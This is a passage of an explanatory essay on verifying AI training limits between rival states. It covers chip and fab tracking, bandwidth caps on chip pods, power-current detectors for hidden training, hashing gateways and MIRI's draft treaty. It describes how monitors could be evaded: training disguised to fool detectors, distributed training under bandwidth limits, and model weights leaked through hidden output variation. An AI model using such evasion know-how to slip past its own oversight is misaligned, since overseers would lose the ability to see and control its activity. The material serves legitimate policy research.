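The factory would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each side watch production in person and on camera, and that the manufacturing equipment be unable to make any other design without their approval. An independent party would test every processor, and experts would take apart about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the experts would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would be 99%. The devices would go to customers at random, so that a cheating state could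 not arrange to receive the altered ones.

All of this is still a proposal. Scher and Thiergart note that there is little precedent for a high-performance processor that rival states both trust, and name OpenTitan as the nearest example.

Even with a trustworthy monitor, the Verifier would still need some trust in the AI chips. In Shavit's scheme, a trusted cluster re-runs parts of the Prover's training, most easily on the same kind of chip. If those chips came from the Prover's factories, a backdoor in them could make a false record pass. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on the Verifier's hardware. The Verifier could also simulate the Prover's chips in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chips themselves, so it would work only for very small tests.

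### Chips that nobody declares

Even a perfect monitoring processor cannot detect chips made without one. To find those, the Verifier has to start at the factories, or fabs. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the range used for efficient AI training. States would register these fabs, and inspectors and cameras would check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin within a year if governments wanted them. Counting wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs print chips, exposes fewer trade secrets than reading a chip's design.

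To find new fabs, the Verifier would track the lithography machines that print circuits onto the wafers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, inspectors would make random visits to confirm that each machine was still on its registered production line.

Finished wafers then go to other plants, which cut them into chips and package them. There are many more of these plants than advanced fabs, so Shavit proposes a chain of custody. Each company would record what it received and passed on, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. The chain would end once the directory listed the chip's owner.

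Verifiers could also count the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside leading AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests monitoring chip design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to enforce limits on research into better chips. Verifiers could also use those records to detect the design of an undeclared AI chip.

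### Could fab monitoring work in China?

Most of these companies are outside China, so other governments could count much of what China buys. But the supply chain constrains China less than the global figures suggest. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, and its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes advanced chips with older lithography machines. To cover these production lines, a verifier would have to track the older machines too, which are more common and also make ordinary chips.

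China is also replacing foreign parts. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is using in-house memory to narrow the gap with Nvidia, whose best chips are still ahead. Each domestic substitute removes a point where outsiders could count Chinese production.

For now, Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted this even as it moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters. During a shortage, diverting chips to a secret project means giving up sales, but diversion is still possible because the project would need only a small share of the chips. If chips ran at half their top speed, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 26,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates put China's stock at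 the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to account for it to within about 1%.

Experience with export controls suggests that tracking chips would be hard. Aarne and Petrie say that the US rules of October 2023 successfully defined the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. Most of these chips came from well-known foreign factories, and sellers still lost track of them after the first sale. A treaty would have one advantage over export controls because the receiving state would have promised to help track the chips, but a state that planned to cheat could break that promise too.

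Chips made before the agreement are another gap in verification. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, and expect it to cover most chips because a few large companies own them. They concede that governments could press companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could conclusively rule out secret government data centers. They still think inspectors could reduce unaccounted-for computing power to a level comparable with other minor sources, such as consumer chips.

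### Why on-chip guarantees depend on the fabs

On-chip mechanisms cover only the chips that contain them, and a state with its own fabs can make chips without them. The Verifier cannot tell from the monitored chips how many others exist, so it also needs a separate way to check the fabs.

Almost by definition, on-chip mechanisms can monitor only the chips that have them. Baker and colleagues describe a partial exception, in which monitored chips work only with other chips that can be verified as monitored. This would prevent a Prover from mixing monitored and unmonitored chips in one cluster, but the Prover could still build a cluster entirely from undeclared chips.

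Aarne and Petrie, who favor FlexHEG, acknowledge that no mechanism would stop a country with independent chip production from making chips without it, so states would have to keep renegotiating which chips need FlexHEG. China can already produce chips independently, although its best chips trail Nvidia's.

Monitored chips also seem unable to reveal unmonitored ones. Baker and colleagues consider the strongest form of on-chip control, chips that block any forbidden work. Even these would provide assurance only after someone had found the fabs, and perhaps older clusters, probably by less technical means such as satellite images and intelligence.

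The argument therefore succeeds, but shows only that on-chip mechanisms are not enough on their own. Fab inspectors can count chips but can't tell what anyone later computes on them, so a Verifier who wants to permit some uses and forbid others still needs a way to monitor the declared chips.

Defenders of on-chip verification can reply that fabs are easier to check. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that secret fabs cannot make leading AI chips today because the fabs required are too large and complex to hide. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment could probably prevent secret production "for years." But a state could instead divert chips from a known fab, so the Verifier would need continuous access to the factories that China regards as central to its independence from the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*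 (2025), a draft treaty, would require that access permanently because it lets chip production continue under monitoring.

The advantage will also shrink as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that secret fabs will become feasible once a dangerous model needs few enough chips for a smaller, simpler fab to supply. But it argues that such a fab would still be easier to find than the data center using its chips, so hidden data centers would become the main problem first. Scher and Thiergart add that highly capable AI might invent ways to make chips without the monitored supply chain.

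Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 26,000 H100s to train today would take about 2,900 in two years. Inspectors who now have to account for China's chips to within about 1% would then have to account for them to within about 0.15%, or an even smaller fraction if China had more chips by then.

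## Could an agreement be verified without trusting the chips?

A Verifier that doubts the Prover's chips can ask for more access to the data centers that house them. Scher and Thiergart argue that access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. For example, proving a chip's location remotely would require better chip security than exists today, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in.

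Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because an inspector looking at a server rack cannot see the computation inside it. One measure that Scher and Thiergart call "especially promising" avoids this problem by restricting the wiring between chips so that they cannot carry out a large training run efficiently.

### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Large-scale training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Running a finished model (inference) needs only enough chips to hold the model, and little besides text has to go in or out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a pod would communicate at the normal 400 gigabits per second or more, but each pod's connection to the outside would carry only one megabit per second. Networking equipment with a physical switch would impose the limit, and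 inspectors and cameras would check the switch without needing access to any code, data or model weights.

The example is based on Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained largely on pods of 128 H100s. Each pod processes different data, and the pods then combine their gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each weight. At two bytes per weight, a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. Each pod has to send and receive one set every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

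Inference moves tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 chips can read about 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kilobytes. Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. A limit of one megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second) is enough for the tokens, but sending one set of gradients at that rate would take about 75 days.

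Loading the model into the pod at the limited speed would also take 75 days, so the switch would have to allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. These full-speed periods would need their own rules, which Scher and Thiergart leave to later work.

Research on distributed training, which spreads a training run across poorly connected sites, has already narrowed the gap. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains alone for many steps before sharing its results. It worked about as well as ordinary training when pods shared 500 times less often, though the model had only 150 million weights. In a later test with 1.1 billion weights, it did slightly worse than ordinary training even when pods shared every 125 steps. Other researchers fine-tuned a model with gradients compressed 117-fold and found no loss in quality.

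Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique could cut the data rate that training needs by a factor of 100, and that a Prover could combine them. Training would then need about 13 megabytes per second, and the limit would still make it roughly 100 times slower, which meets their standard for a strong safeguard. But a further hundredfold reduction would eliminate that slowdown. The Verifier could respond by lowering the limit, because tokens can probably be compressed to less than a tenth of the size assumed in the example. Scher and Thiergart think better training methods are unlikely to close the gap completely, although the limit may have to change over time.

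Changes in how models are trained are a more serious threat. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that developers might come to use most of their computing power to generate training data. Generating data is inference, which the limit allows. Reinforcement learning partly works this way, because the model produces the attempts it learns from. The larger the share of a training run that goes to generating attempts, the less a bandwidth limit slows it.

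Scher and Thiergart rate the measure as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors would have to check pods for hidden connections, including wireless ones. Pods that produce images or video might need a higher limit and closer oversight. A state that left the agreement could quickly restore the normal wiring.

### Network taps, sensors and people

Bandwidth limits restrict what chips can do, but a Verifier may also want evidence of how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, one built into the chips and five outside them. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own.

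A network tap copies the data that chips send one another, so the Verifier can compare it with the work the Prover declared. FlexHEG is an advanced version of this idea. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. A trusted cluster first re-runs samples of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine, as in proof-of-learning. The Verifier then estimates how much computing the declared work required and compares that with the amount the sensors indicate. Any large difference could come from hidden work.

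| Layer | What it can establish | What the Verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | The data exchanged between chips fits the declared work | The taps, and the cluster that analyzes their data |
| Analog sensors | The declared work accounts for all of the chips' activity | The sensors, the trusted cluster, and estimates of how efficiently the work should run |
| Whistleblowers | Any type of violation, including hidden data centers | That someone who knows about it will report it |
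| Interviews | Any type of violation, through inconsistent answers | That staff cannot lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Any type of violation, even without the Prover's cooperation | The agency's own sources, which other states may be unable to check |

Technicians could add taps and sensors to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these devices until researchers solve several open problems. One is how to tell from network data that a cluster ran only the claimed work.

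The layers that rely on people are available sooner and can uncover data centers that have no taps or sensors. But nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A secret project with a few loyal staff might never produce a whistleblower. Better lie detection could make interviews more informative, but governments could also abuse it.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped an analog probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours while the chip sat idle, ran a small language model, trained one or did unrelated work. A detection program learned the current patterns of idling and inference and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating.

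The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test on one day's recordings, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

Programs that learn to detect training from examples can be less reliable when it is disguised in unfamiliar ways. Kimpson describes two such programs from earlier in 2026, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, which were 97% and 98% accurate, respectively, under ordinary conditions. Against some disguises they had not seen, their detection rates fell to as little as 48% and 43%, although an additional test raised Gargiulo and Kulp's back to at least 98%. Kimpson did not test the disguise that had lowered detection the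 most, so it is unclear whether the new method would do better against it.

The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the Prover secretly trains a model while the recordings are being made, the program can learn to treat training as permitted and then miss it without any warning. The Verifier therefore has to supervise the recording, which requires access to the data center.

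Large data centers may be much harder to monitor. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model. If each of 100,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They might look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, which a large training run should cause, but an experiment on one chip cannot show how well this would work.

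*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that each side may distrust the monitoring equipment. It proposes a gateway on every data line between a data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes to the inspecting side (the Verifier), while the inspected side (the Prover) keeps the data. Later, the Verifier can choose hashes at random and have a secure facility check the corresponding data. If the Prover had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

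The Verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes, but the Prover does not have to. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, gives the Prover a copy of everything the processor sends to the Verifier. The Prover can then confirm that the hashes are correct and that the processor is sending nothing else. The gateway uses random numbers to overwrite parts of network messages that could carry hidden information. To generate these numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the two are combined so that neither side controls the result.

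So far this is only a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built similar filtering devices that run at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The largest remaining leak comes from the AI models' own output. A Prover could hide information in the small differences between repeated runs, which the Verifier has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The gateway also does not stop forbidden training inside the data center, though it makes the results hard to get out as long as the building has no other connection to the outside.

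Two companies are now working with whole servers. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, describes a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of H200s with a method for checking the chips' work by recomputing it. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers for a government-funded red team, which looks for ways to defeat the protections, controls the test plan and publishes what it finds, including failures. The post is the companies' own account of work in progress and gives no results. Lucid's testbed could provide the more useful evidence, because a red team can adapt its attacks to the protections, and Kimpson's experiment did not test disguises that adapted to the detector.

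### How MIRI's draft treaty would check training

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that relies mainly on access for verification. The treaty would halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

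States would accept continuous monitoring at the declared facilities. An international technical body would choose the methods, which could include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running declared work. The body could also limit bandwidth. If it could not get enough assurance about some chips, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors could verify that the chips stayed off. The treaty could therefore take effect before the newer technology was ready, though this would leave some chips idle.

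The draft includes on-chip mechanisms as one optional method. MIRI's team thinks owners could probably get around the security of current chips, and expects adequate mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop. Those mechanisms could then allow AI chips to be used in more ways with fewer inspections, and perhaps outside declared facilities.

Scher worked on both the draft and the 2024 report. The report surveyed methods for three example goals and did not propose a treaty, but it already treated access as a substitute for immature technology. It also described adding a FlexHEG device to existing chips as especially promising. The draft relies on inspectors first and leaves such devices for later, partly because MIRI's team knew of no significant progress in on-chip mechanisms since an estimate from early 2024. The draft also covers much smaller clusters, including any with more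 than 16 chips, while the 2024 report warned that distributed training could combine sites with about 5,000 chips each.

The draft would also ban research into training methods that could escape monitoring, including distributed training. The ban would help preserve bandwidth limits, and states would enforce it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI's team thinks enforcement is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research.

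Hidden clusters are a greater difficulty. MIRI's team assumes 8-bit arithmetic, with which about 130 H100s running at half speed could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The team expects that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A cluster large enough to break the limit might therefore escape notice. The draft adds sales records, whistleblowers and inspections at suspected sites, but these depend partly on help from the government under suspicion. A higher limit would be easier to verify, but would allow training that MIRI wants to prevent.

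### Would the United States and China accept it?

MIRI's team acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but researchers from both countries are discussing verification. In November, Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) to support dialogue. The paper proposes turning broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that each side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways to conduct research that both countries would trust. It concludes that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

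Some Chinese experts also favor technical evidence over promises. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a Tsinghua University website, Dong suggests keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can prove to outsiders that an event happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That would be less intrusive than admitting inspectors, but in 2023 Shavit found such proofs far too inefficient for training large models.

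The US and Chinese governments have moved more slowly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces their AI dialogue to the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and notes that China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome before Washington had made a matching statement. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that officials proposed a system in September for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, but that mistrust remained an obstacle.

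Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). According to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

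None of these announced outcomes limits AI training or requires either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors. An incident channel could still be useful, but it depends on each government choosing to report incidents. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would let the two countries test equipment together before agreeing on any limits.

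If rival states did negotiate limits, each would have to decide how much access to give the other. Inspectors could learn where a country keeps its chips and how many it has, and might use their visits to spy. MIRI's team accepts that verification could expose sensitive information. Bandwidth limits reduce this risk because inspectors would examine cables and switches rather than code. Nuclear treaties offer precedents for inspections. START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the perimeters of former production sites and weigh departing vehicles, but could not go inside. Data centers would probably require more intrusive access, because power, heat and network traffic measured from outside give only partial evidence of what the chips are doing.

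Relying on hardware would mean fewer inspector visits, but a hidden flaw could let a rival cheat for years without the Verifier noticing, whereas the Verifier would know at once if a country expelled inspectors. The chips' owner would also have to trust the hardware, and inspectors would still have to visit the fabs and any suspected secret sites. For an agreement in the next few years, admitting inspectors therefore looks less risky for most data centers.

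Military and intelligence data centers are the hardest to verify. MIRI's draft allows foreign inspectors less access there and allows more automated monitoring, so verification at the most secretive facilities would depend most on equipment that neither side yet has reason to trust.
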